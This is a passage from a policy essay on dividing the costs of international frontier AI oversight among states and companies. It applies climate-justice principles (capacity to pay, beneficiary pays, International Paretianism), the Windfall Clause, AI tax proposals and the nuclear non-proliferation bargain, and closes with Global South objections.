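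The results depend on choices that users of the formula must make. With all the weight on capacity, the American share for 2010 falls to 29.7 percent, and with all of it on responsibility, the share rises to 36.4 percent. The designers' later tool lets users set the weights, the start date and how steeply obligations rise with income, and does not offer a single correct result, according to SEI's *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator*. The Climate Equity Reference Project, which runs the tool, says that the tool can divide any global climate effort expressed in money but cannot estimate how much adaptation the world requires. Someone would likewise have to work out the budget for AI oversight separately.

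The designers admitted that their plan was politically impossible at the time, but they defended it on practical grounds. They argued that rich countries could not stabilise the climate without the South, and that the South would not commit itself if doing so threatened its development. This defence is much weaker for AI. Southern governments had leverage over the climate because their countries' emissions were large and growing, but most of them host no frontier AI developer. Their refusal to monitor AI use or report incidents would matter, but it would not by itself defeat an agreement between the frontier states, so the case for applying the scheme to AI has to rest more heavily on fairness.

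### Fault, imprudence and success

The most common objection to the capability principle is that it makes people pay for something that was not their fault. Caney replies that when no culprit can pay, someone blameless will bear the burden anyway. If the advantaged do not pay, either the poor will or the victims will suffer the harm. The advantaged have the least to complain about, since they can pay without giving up any reasonable interest. This reply works only for the Remainder, so it does not justify charging a Norwegian taxpayer for a risk created by a solvent developer.

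In a thesis on sharing the burdens of climate change, McLaughlin offers another defence, arguing that the ability-to-pay principle is sound in itself and can also stand in for historical responsibility. Using it as a stand-in is reasonable for climate change because rich countries have generally emitted more. But wealth is a poor guide to who creates frontier AI risk, because most rich countries host no frontier developer, while China, whose average income is much lower, hosts several.

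The principle may also reward imprudence. Vågerö and colleagues note a criticism that allocations by capability count only a country's present means and ignore how it came to have them. If two countries were equally rich 30 years ago, and one saved and invested while the other's rulers wasted the money, the careful country now has to pay part of the careless one's share. Caney's surcharge doesn't help, because it applies to unjust gains and the careful country has none. A better reply is that the people who would pay are often not the people who were careless, especially where they could not vote their rulers out. An income threshold for individuals protects them and still charges anyone who got rich from the waste. But the objection still has some force for democracies whose voters chose to spend rather than save.

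Basing obligations on a state's current capacity is most problematic where a government can choose to reduce that capacity. If duties to test AI systems depended on how many expert staff a state employed, a frontier state could shrink its obligations by closing its testing institute. Negotiators should therefore measure what a state could do with its resources if it tried.

Economists more often worry that higher rates for the successful will discourage success. Shue gives three replies. An arrangement can provide strong incentives and still be unfair. More production is not always desirable, particularly where it does damage. Even where it is desirable, people may need some incentive to produce more, but not necessarily the largest possible one. He accepts that a loss of incentive can sometimes justify a less steep rate, which is why his principle is that the richest should "normally" contribute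 most.

His point about production applies directly to frontier AI, where even some leading developers now support slowing down. The incentive to do safety work is a separate concern. A company that builds excellent tools for detecting dangerous behaviour should not have to test everybody's models at its own expense because it built them. It may well owe others the use of those tools, but wealthy states should help pay for the work.

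### Money and the power to act

International human rights law already links duties to means. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point out that less developed states cannot provide health care or social security to the same extent as rich ones, and that lawyers have come to tie duties to what each actor can do. The paper also describes a moral duty to support societies that start from a weaker position. Applying this to AI means asking whether a state can pay for safety, make systems safer, or both, because these require different resources.

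The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) made a similar distinction when it listed ability to pay and opportunity to reduce emissions as separate criteria, alongside responsibility. Climate negotiators often did not need to separate ability to pay from opportunity, because cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much good in India as in Ohio, and money could fund cuts almost anywhere. Under Greenhouse Development Rights, rich countries' obligations would typically have exceeded their entire domestic emissions by 2030, and they would have met the excess by paying for cuts elsewhere.

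With frontier AI, being able to pay often doesn't make a country able to act. Norway is rich but hosts no frontier developer. It could fund a testing laboratory, but it could not examine an unreleased American model unless the developer or the US government let it in, and it could not pay to secure a data centre in Texas if the owner refused. Its wealth therefore supports a duty to contribute to a fund for shared testing, for training regulators and for incident offices in countries below Shue's floor. The UN's scale of assessments already sets members' contributions to its budget roughly by ability to pay.

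Frontier states have both money and the power to act, but the two are not proportional. China would owe much less than the United States to a fund that charged states on income above a threshold, but its lower average income is no reason to leave a dangerous Chinese model untested. Caney argues that if the person next to you at a table falls seriously ill and you are well placed to help, you should, even though you did not cause the illness. Suppose one diner is rich and another is a doctor. The rich diner can pay for the ambulance, but the doctor has to treat the patient, whatever she earns.

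Like the doctor, a frontier state is well placed to help in three ways. It can require developers to test models before release and let outsiders check the results. It can make them protect model weights from theft, which only the developers can do while the weights are on their servers. And it can restrain development, because only those able to build a system can choose not to build it. The duties that follow from these abilities overlap with those that come from creating the risk, but they extend further. For example, a developer with a perfect safety record may still be best able to find flaws in a rival's open-weight model, and so have a duty to look for them and warn others.

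Restraint is harder to justify by capability alone than testing or security. The principle covers burdens that a party can carry without great sacrifice. Testing and security probably qualify, given what frontier developers already spend. But a government that slows down while its rival does not may lose a military advantage, and it will not regard that as a small sacrifice. Capability therefore supports a duty to stop alone much less than a duty to offer restraint on condition that the rival accepts it too. It also supports a duty to help build the inspections that would let each side check the other.

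A chip-making economy has influence out of proportion to its income. Taiwan produces about 1 percent of the world's output, so a levy on income would miss nearly everything it could contribute through TSMC's chip factories. Its government could require TSMC's customers to record where chips go and restrict supplies to developers that refuse inspection. These steps would cost Taiwan sales and expose it to political pressure, so richer states that benefit should share the loss. Taiwan is also not a UN member and relies on American support for its security, so it could not easily use its position against Washington's wishes and has a weaker duty to do so.

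An index like the one in Greenhouse Development Rights is suitable for dividing the costs, but the duties to test, secure and restrain should be kept separate from it, and payment should not excuse any state from them. If technical power were added to the index as a third term to calculate one obligation for each state, the weighted sum would let a state make up for a low score on one item with a high payment on another. A frontier state could then pay a large sum and leave its most dangerous models untested.

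## The case for charging those who benefit

Someone who bought shares in a chip maker ten years ago may have grown rich from frontier AI without building a model. A charge on developers would affect this investor only through lower returns, and the capability principle would treat the gain like any other wealth. Under the benefit principle, the investor should give up part of the gain because it came from an activity that endangers others.

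The political theorist Edward Page defended this principle for climate policy in *Give it up for climate change* (2012) and applied it to tropical forests in *Qui bono?* (2015). These forests absorb carbon dioxide for everyone's benefit, but many are in developing countries, which lose farmland and timber revenue by leaving them standing. Page proposes that rich states pay for conservation and forest states carry it out. He argues that developed countries hold over 80 percent of the world's wealth and that much of it would not exist without the emissions of the past two and a half centuries. In his view, they should give up some of that wealth until the danger has passed or the gains traceable to those emissions run out. The same division of labour would suit the testing of frontier models.

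Page rejects the alternative of charging states for the protection they will receive from the forests. Under that rule, a rich country that faced little danger from climate change would pay little, however much it had gained from burning coal.

### Gains from a wrong and gains from harm

One version of the principle covers only gains from wrongdoing. Duus-Otterström (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, illustrates it with three café owners. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a false rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave gains as many customers by luck, after lightning makes a tree outside his café unusually beautiful. Clare and Dave are equally innocent, but Andrew's plan succeeds as long as Clare keeps the extra income, so she has a reason to give it up that Dave does not. The philosopher Daniel Butt adds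 that people undermine their own condemnation of an injustice if they refuse to reverse its effects because they profit from them.

A broader version of the principle applies even when nobody is to blame. Barry and Kirby, in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, imagine two villages that fish in the same river, with no reason to think the fish could run out. The upstream village stores large catches in the snow until the downstream village goes hungry. The upstream villagers should share the stored fish, and if they had given it to a neighbouring town, that town should share it. Caney considers a related rule under which people who could not have foreseen the harm they caused would be liable only if they had gained from the activity. People who gained have less to complain about, because paying might leave them no worse off than if they had never begun.

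The two versions can produce very different charges when applied to AI. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $10 billion, but would have made $8 billion if it had taken proper precautions and released its model later. Butt measures gains by comparing the actual world with one in which everyone had acted justly, so on his approach the gain from the wrong is $2 billion. If any gain from a dangerous activity counts, the figure is $10 billion.

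The narrow version has the stronger moral basis, but someone must first show that the developer did wrong. The broad version avoids that dispute, but would also charge a careful company for making something useful. It is most convincing as a way to cover the costs of defence and oversight that others already bear.

### Unwanted gains, spent gains and mismatched gains

Nobody chooses to be born in an industrial country, so it seems unfair to charge people for benefits they could not refuse. Page replies that keeping the benefits is voluntary. Governments have understood climate change since the 1980s, and very few have done much to stop their citizens from benefiting. In the case of AI, this reply applies well to an investor, who can sell, but much less well to a bank's customers, who may not know that the bank uses a frontier model. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*,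 suggests that the duty may vary with a person's intentions in acquiring and using the benefit, which would spare the bank's customers more than the investor.

Caney objects that many of those who benefited from industrialisation are dead, and the living should not have to pay for everyone's gains. Barry and Kirby answer that people need to give up only the gains they hold themselves. If these do not cover the damage, other principles must determine who pays the rest. But this means that someone who quickly spends a windfall escapes the charge. The problem is smaller for AI companies that put their revenue into data centres, because they still hold the gain in another form.

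Caney also doubts that anyone alive has gained from industrialisation. Without it, different people would have been born, so today's people cannot be better off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It hardly affects AI at present, because nearly everyone who profits from frontier models was alive before anyone built them.

A more serious problem is that a developer's gain may not match the harm it causes. Suppose one developer earns $10 million from a careless release that causes $5 billion of damage, while another earns $20 billion from a safe product. A levy on all gains would raise almost all its money from the safe developer. Under the narrow version, the safe developer owes nothing and the careless one's shareholders give up $10 million, leaving $4.99 billion to be assigned under the responsibility and capability principles. The benefit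 principle can therefore limit what an innocent party owes, but it can't measure the damage.

Robert Huseby rejects the beneficiary-pays principle altogether in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015). He argues that many of the good reasons for making beneficiaries pay have nothing to do with the benefit. Other critics think luck explains these cases, because some people are better off than others through no merit of their own. Barry and Kirby reply with the example of a law firm that unfairly blocks women's promotion. They argue that the men who gained owe something to those women in particular, whereas if the duty rested on luck, the men could compensate any unlucky person. Duus-Otterström concedes that it is easier to show that people should give up unjust gains than that a particular victim should receive them.

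The principle that beneficiaries should pay entered the climate debate as an answer to objections against "polluter pays". García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, argues that turning to it was unjustified. There is less reason to do so for AI, because its developers are still around to pay. Charging beneficiaries is more useful as a backup for when a developer fails, and as a claim on profits far larger than any safety bill.

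### Whose gains count

Profits alone are a poor guide to who is gaining from AI. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) puts new investment by America's largest cloud companies at more than £1 trillion, yet *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to become profitable. Much of what AI companies and their backers spend is income for chip makers and builders. A charge on this year's profits could therefore fall mainly on these suppliers, while developers' owners may become rich on paper as share prices rise.

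The table uses invented figures for one year's gains. Users gain when a service is worth more to them than they pay for it.

| Gains in one year | United States | China | Taiwan | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' profits | $40 billion | $10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers' profits | $110 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | 0 |
| Users' gains | $50 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion | $185 billion |
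| Share of bill, developers only | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of bill, developers and suppliers | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Share of bill, all gains | 40% | 16% | 7% | 37% |

Counting users as beneficiaries halves the American share of the bill and assigns 37 percent of it to countries that would otherwise pay nothing. Most of those countries' gains are also spread among millions of people, in amounts that no tax office can observe. Assigning profits to shareholders' home countries would also shift shares. If foreigners owned a quarter of the American companies, the American share of all profits would fall from 75 to about 56 percent. Host governments gain tax revenue too, but it comes out of the same profits, so negotiators must not count it twice.

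Profits above a high threshold are the best place to start charging, because they are visible and those who earn them can afford to pay. Users should generally be exempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* points out that a person can benefit from emissions and remain very poor, and a farmer who gets free advice from a chatbot can be in the same position.

### Promises made before the profits

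The largest gains from AI may be years away, and nobody knows which companies will make them. A levy can't collect those gains yet, but companies could promise now to pay if they make them. Such a promise costs them little today, and they have more reason to accept it while each of them might still lose out to a competitor.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies sign a promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The share rises in brackets, like income tax, but the brackets depend on the company's profit relative to world economic output. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

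| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profit. If world output is about $120 trillion, a signatory would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion, and one that earned $300 billion would owe only $1.8 billion. The clause is therefore a poor source of money for safety work needed now.

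The amount the clause raises also depends on how many companies share the profits. If five companies in the 2060 example earned $1 trillion each, they would owe $36.6 billion in total, instead of the $488 billion that one company would owe on the same profits. That may be reasonable if the worry is one company's dominance, but it gives a successful company a strong motive to split itself up. The clause would need to treat companies under common ownership as one.

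Timing matters just as much, because a developer becomes less likely to sign as it gets closer to a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, although payments that start in 2060 seem to give a figure nearer $1 billion. Either amount is modest for a large company. But a company with a 10 percent chance of the same profits within ten years would face an expected cost of roughly $200 billion.

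The paper acknowledges that companies could evade the clause through contractual loopholes or creative accounting, and that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word. A company that earned almost 2 percent of world output would be hard to beat in court. Signatories might also fall behind rivals that never signed.

Critics may ask why a private fund should spend this money when elected governments could tax it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a company can sign without waiting for a political majority, and that most taxes do not send money abroad. They leave the choice of who would distribute the money to later work, but their criteria for it include the developers' own interests, so that companies feel comfortable signing, as well as accountability and public legitimacy. Giving the payers this much influence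 is hard to reconcile with the benefit principle, because companies that owe the money have no special claim to choose how others use it.

Host states could themselves pledge part of their tax revenue from AI profits above an agreed threshold. This would cover companies that refused to sign a pledge of their own, and an international body could control the spending. It would still depend on the host government to honor the pledge after the money arrived.

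### Levies and public stakes

Recent proposals go beyond voluntary donations. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund among the ways to share financial proceeds. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options for American governments, including taxes on AI revenue, windfall profits and tokens, the units of text that models process. A developer with $50 billion in revenue and $60 billion in costs would pay nothing under a profits tax but $500 million under a 1 percent revenue tax. The revenue tax could therefore fund oversight now, though customers would probably pay part of it.

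Public ownership captures gains that have not yet become profits. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also presents a tax as the way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Byrne, a British member of parliament, wants a National AI Dividend Fund for the UK.

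Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and weak profits. There is a real danger that such a stake would discourage regulation, because a government that owned half of its leading developers would lose money whenever it slowed them down.

Hale (2026) reports that Sanders justified the stake as a way to "reclaim what was stolen from us". *Democratising AI* (2023) makes a milder version of this argument from a past wrong, saying that sharing profits would compensate people for the centuries of human effort behind the training data. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, complain that the word "benefits" hides that the profits come from extraction. But people all over the world produced the data. If using their work without permission was wrong, a fund that pays only Americans charges the right companies but leaves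 out most of the people they wronged. The risks also cross borders, so the same objection applies if the wrong was exposing others to danger.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to gain materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They give the example of a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. On this view, the women who needed the forceps had a claim to them that did not depend on how much the family earned.

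These are separate claims, and the difference matters once a fund has covered the cost of safety. Testing and oversight would probably use only a small part of $488 billion a year. Page's principle would justify collecting enough to deal with the danger, but anything more would need a different justification, such as the universal entitlement that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend.

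## The case for terms that leave every state better off

The United States would owe the largest share whether costs were allocated by responsibility, capability or benefit, but it can refuse to sign a treaty. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that governments join treaties voluntarily and define their interests narrowly, mainly as wealth and security. They conclude that a treaty is feasible only if every state that joins believes it will be better off, judged by its own priorities. They call this condition International Paretianism, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and describe it as a practical constraint, not an ethical principle.

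Posner and Weisbach (2013) point out in *International Paretianism* that requiring a treaty to leave every state better off rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. They argue that a climate treaty is the wrong place to right past wrongs (corrective justice) or to move wealth from rich to poor (distributive justice). If large emitters reject a treaty that demands both, the planet keeps warming and poor countries get neither the money nor the protection. Posner and Weisbach think people who want redistribution should pursue it by other means, such as foreign aid. They keep one moral demand, that states have a duty to join a climate agreement and not free-ride on it.

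### Paying the state that loses most

An invented example shows what this would mean for AI. State A leads in frontier AI, State B is its rival, and State C has no frontier developer. They are considering an agreement to cap training compute and require testing, which would take effect only if all three joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, compared with having no agreement.

| | State A | State B | State C | Total |
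|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in safety | +60 | +50 | +40 | +150 |
| Cost of the cap and tests | −80 | −30 | −5 | −115 |
| Result without payments | −20 | +20 | +35 | +35 |
| Result if B pays A 10 and C pays A 20 | +10 | +10 | +15 | +35 |
| Result if A and B each pay C 10 | −30 | +10 | +55 | +35 |

The agreement is worth 35 to the three states together, but A would lose 20 by joining, so it refuses. Side payments from B and C persuade A to join. The terms in the last row are closer to the responsibility principle, because the two states that create the danger compensate the one that does not, but A rejects those terms and C ends up with nothing instead of 55.

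The side payments go to A, which may have done more than anyone else to create the danger. Posner and Weisbach accept the equivalent for climate change. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, they write that the best treaty could require payments to rich countries like the United States, possibly from very poor ones. Gardiner asks whether this is extortion. Budolfson, in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, writes that the argument for such payments is widespread. Its supporters, including the philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, think compensating large emitters is unjust but that we should promote it anyway, because nothing better is feasible.

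Payments of this kind also create bad incentives before the talks begin. If A built more data centres first, so that the cap would cost it 100 instead of 80, it could demand 20 more. A would also gain by appearing unworried. If its leaders really valued the extra safety at only 20, they would need more than 60 to join, while B and C could afford at most 55 between them. The deal would collapse even though the danger was the same. Since each state judges its gains by its own priorities, the government that takes the risk least seriously gets the most generous terms or prevents an agreement.

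### Treaties that enforce themselves

Suppose that B and C pay and A signs. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett considers this the easier part of the problem. No outside authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or comply with it, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to stay in and comply, given how the others will react if it does not.

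The payment of 30 in the example fails this test. Suppose A's own restraint accounts for 40 of its 60 in safety gains. If A takes the money and secretly ignores the limits while B and C respect theirs, it saves 80 in costs and loses 40 in safety, and finishes at +50 instead of +10. Even if B and C find out at once and stop paying, A finishes at +20. To keep A honest through payments alone, B and C would have to offer more than 40 and make the money conditional on inspections. Otherwise, they would need to threaten A with some other loss.

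Threats are hard to make credible because punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A country that cuts off chip sales to a cheat loses the revenue, so the cheat may doubt that the country will follow through. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the possible gains are largest, because large gains from cheating call for penalties that would hurt the punisher too much to be credible. States can also renegotiate after one of them cheats, and with three or more parties there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation.

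Barrett also warns against judging a treaty by its number of members. Countries can all sign and still free-ride by agreeing to do very little. This could well happen with the multilateral framework that Guterres wants within a year, because a text that 193 governments can accept quickly is likely to require little of the two that matter most. Barrett advised climate negotiators to work out what they could enforce before arguing about who should do how much.

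Trade restrictions are more credible if the countries imposing them would suffer from inaction, as Barrett found with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The same may be true of AI, because if a cap led developers to move their data centres to countries outside the agreement, its members would have their own reasons to stop supplying those countries with chips. Barrett adds that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and that a country with little interest in the problem should receive compensation if others make it take part.

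Neither frontier state wants to limit itself first. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, suggest that each country pass a law that binds it only when other countries pass laws that meet its conditions. In their example, one country offers to cut a tonne of carbon for every two tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. Three others each offer to cut 8 billion if the global total reaches 30 billion. Together the offers total 34 billion, which meets every country's conditions, so all four become binding without a treaty.

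The US Congress could pass a law of this kind that caps training runs once China adopts an equivalent cap. Neither country would then have to go first, but each would still need to know whether the other was obeying its own law. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations. They also acknowledge that countries already acting unconditionally have less to offer, so a careful government would again have less bargaining power than a reckless one.

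### Better off than what?

The table's zero point is a world where A and B already endanger C without its consent. C pays A for relief from a risk that A helped create. If A had a duty to stop even without payment, it would have no claim to the money.

Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, argues that a government must take account of the harm its policies do to foreigners if the policies contribute substantially to that harm, the foreigners' own states cannot block it, the harm affects a vital interest such as physical safety, and another policy would spare everybody's vital interests. Shue had carbon emissions in mind, but lax supervision of frontier AI could meet the same conditions if exposing people to a serious risk counts as harming them.

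Posner and Weisbach can reply that A won't accept this starting point, however good the argument for it. They may be right, but predicting A's refusal doesn't justify it. It may be sensible to pay a blackmailer even though he has no right to the money.

The prediction may not hold forever, either. Shue notes that in 1945 states agreed in the UN Charter not to start wars, after centuries of regarding war as a normal way to pursue their interests. Steele, in *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions*, also questions what supporters of International Paretianism mean by "feasible". Negotiators who treat a government's present attitude as fixed may give up terms that it would have accepted a few years later. Waiting is riskier with AI, though, because the technology changes faster than attitudes usually do.

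Fairness can also decide whether a deal is possible. Shue argues that people do not willingly cooperate with those who refuse to treat them fairly. If C refuses on principle to pay a state that endangers it, only B can pay A. B can offer at most 20, which only brings A back to zero, so the agreement fails. The sociologist Timmons Roberts and the political scientist Bradley Parks argued that something similar had happened in climate talks. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, they thought inequality had created mistrust and that the South would cooperate only if it saw the North acting fairly.

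States do not always refuse unfair terms. Central American governments joined a free trade agreement with the United States whose terms many critics consider exploitative, presumably because staying out looked worse. A poor country that needs access to AI might do the same. Posner and Weisbach can also treat a state's resentment of unfair terms as one of the priorities by which it judges a deal. But then negotiators have to take fairness into account and cannot leave it for another forum.

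Even if every party is purely self-interested, many different terms would leave them all better off. In the example, A could receive anything between 20 and 55. B and C keep almost all of the agreement's benefit if the amount is near 20, and A gets almost all of it if the amount is near 55. Bargaining power will settle the amount unless the parties agree on a principle, so the three principles could still guide the division of the surplus without giving any party a reason to refuse.

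### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the bargain that people most often propose as a model for AI. It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, a form of grandfathering. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it. Every member also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

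Most states that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept that commitment. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. This record fits Posner and Weisbach's theory well, because most countries are safer without the bomb as long as their neighbours don't have it either.

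The record on peaceful technology is more mixed. The IAEA helps its members with cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety, but it funds this work mainly from voluntary contributions, while it funds inspections largely from compulsory dues. Technology supplied for peaceful purposes can also help countries build weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporting countries responded by tightening their controls. In 2008 they exempted India from a central part of those controls, although it had never joined the NPT. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

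Disarmament has caused more resentment than any other part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia reduced their arsenals as the Cold War ended. But none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty has disarmed. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Arms Control Association was still making the complaint in 2026, in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

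The broken promise does not explain every failure. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement, as the two before it had, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, which this time was Iran. Resentment has made some members unwilling to do more, though it has not led many to leave. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, for example, ruled out new obligations under the treaty, including wider inspections, until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. This kind of refusal would harm an AI agreement more, because its members would have to tighten the rules repeatedly as systems became more capable.

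### Copying the bargain for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote access to AI and monitor safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by allowing only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI to import the most advanced chips. Belfield would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits and security features built into the chips. Chips are easier to control than nuclear materials in one respect, because many steps in their production depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

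This arrangement copies the offer of technology in return for safeguards, but it has no equivalent of the promise to disarm. Belfield also describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, led by the United States, that would train frontier systems itself. Countries outside the partnership would accept controls while its members kept the most powerful technology. Belfield admits that the case would weaken if developers learned to build frontier systems with much less compute, because chips would then be worth less as a reward and as a means of control.

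*Chips for Peace*, by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a similar deal. Members of a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, and share benefits to compensate for the cost of regulation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* develops the idea from the standpoint of American interests and argues that such benefits would probably not be enough for China. If China stopped its most advanced AI work in return for money or access, the United States could later break its word and keep sole control of a decisive technology. China might therefore insist on sharing power, such as having a say in how the United States used its best models.

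The article suggests ways to make American promises more believable, such as moving in small steps that either side can reverse, or placing valuable assets in escrow so that whoever broke the agreement would lose them. It concedes that these methods may stop working once one country's AI makes it strong enough to break promises without serious consequences. The nuclear powers had a smaller advantage than that, and they still did not disarm. Countries should therefore get what they are owed when they accept limits, not a promise of it later.

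### National control and open markets

Posner and Weisbach want a treaty that benefits everyone, while the current US administration wants no global controls at all. There are serious arguments for the administration's position. A national regulator can rewrite a testing rule in weeks, while governments may need years to amend a treaty, and new frontier models appear every few months. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but not an international agency. If a democracy keeps to a treaty's limits while a secretive rival cheats, the less careful developer may gain the lead. Companies competing for customers already sell capable systems in poor countries, whose people might wait much longer for them under negotiated rules. The United States also has its own reasons to invest in safety, because it has so much to lose.

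It probably does, but only up to a point. In the example, A acting alone would consider its own 60 in safety gains and ignore the 90 that go to B and C. National control also stops at the border, so American regulators cannot test a Chinese model before its release, however dangerous it might be to Americans. Open markets don't solve this problem, because prices leave out the risk to outsiders. The market is not fully open either. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and a country that depends on American technology can lose access through a decision it had no part in.

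The worry about cheating is the best of these arguments. It is a good reason to reject limits that nobody can verify, but a much weaker reason to reject a narrow agreement with inspections, an expiry date and a right to withdraw if the other side cheats. Washington has already accepted one limited deal with Beijing, on AI incidents. By Posner and Weisbach's standard, Washington should judge each further proposal by whether it would make Americans better off, rather than refuse to negotiate at all.

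## Objections from Global South scholars and governments

The invented State C, which hosted no frontier developer, judged an agreement by the safety it gained and the money it paid. Real governments in that position also ask who wrote the terms, whether the terms would stop them from building their own AI, and what the frontier states already owe them. Their answers vary. The Global South includes India, with 1.4 billion people and a large software industry, and Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people.

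In their submissions to the Global Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. ITU reports that transparency and human oversight also ranked high. It sorts the submissions by type of organisation and not by region, so these rankings do not show whether the South favours development and the North safety. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the submission of a coalition of Southern civil society groups, also includes safety among its priorities. Governments may have ranked capacity-building first partly because they would have to enforce any safety rule, which a ministry cannot do without trained staff.

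Governments explained their positions more fully at the UN in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) sets out statements from many countries outside China and the Western AI powers. Seven of these statements show how widely the positions differ.

| Government | Position on rules and limits | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls for pacing seriously, but fears gatekeeping | Decisions in universal forums under the UN |
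| Nigeria | Refuses to let "paranoia" decide its technological future | Partners for its young technologists |
| India | Each nation should shape its own AI ecosystem | National models, and partnerships with the Global South |
| DR Congo | Developing countries should help write the standards | A capacity-building fund, and attention to its minerals |
| South Africa | Wants a global framework with guardrails | An African role in the rules, and more mineral processing in Africa |
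| Barbados | AI needs rules, because it will affect every state | A chance for every state to shape them |
| Argentina | Opposes preemptive regulation | Limited liability and tax incentives for companies |

### Harms that people already suffer

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their *Joint statement* (2026) just before the Global Dialogue opened in July 2026. According to CADE, the Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation, is one of the groups behind the Forum. It convened a strategy meeting for the Forum in Johannesburg with APC, an international network of digital rights groups.

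The coalitions complain that international declarations consistently ignore or play down the harm AI already does. Their examples include human rights violations, environmental damage, and discrimination against marginalised people when public services use AI to make decisions about them. They want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems such as spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition, according to the full text published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation.

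This objection has force because regulators have limited attention and staff. When an automated system wrongly refuses someone a welfare payment, the loss is certain, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, and a treaty obliges it to assign five of them to reports on frontier models that foreign laboratories have already tested. The regulator can then check only half as many of the systems its own country's ministries use.

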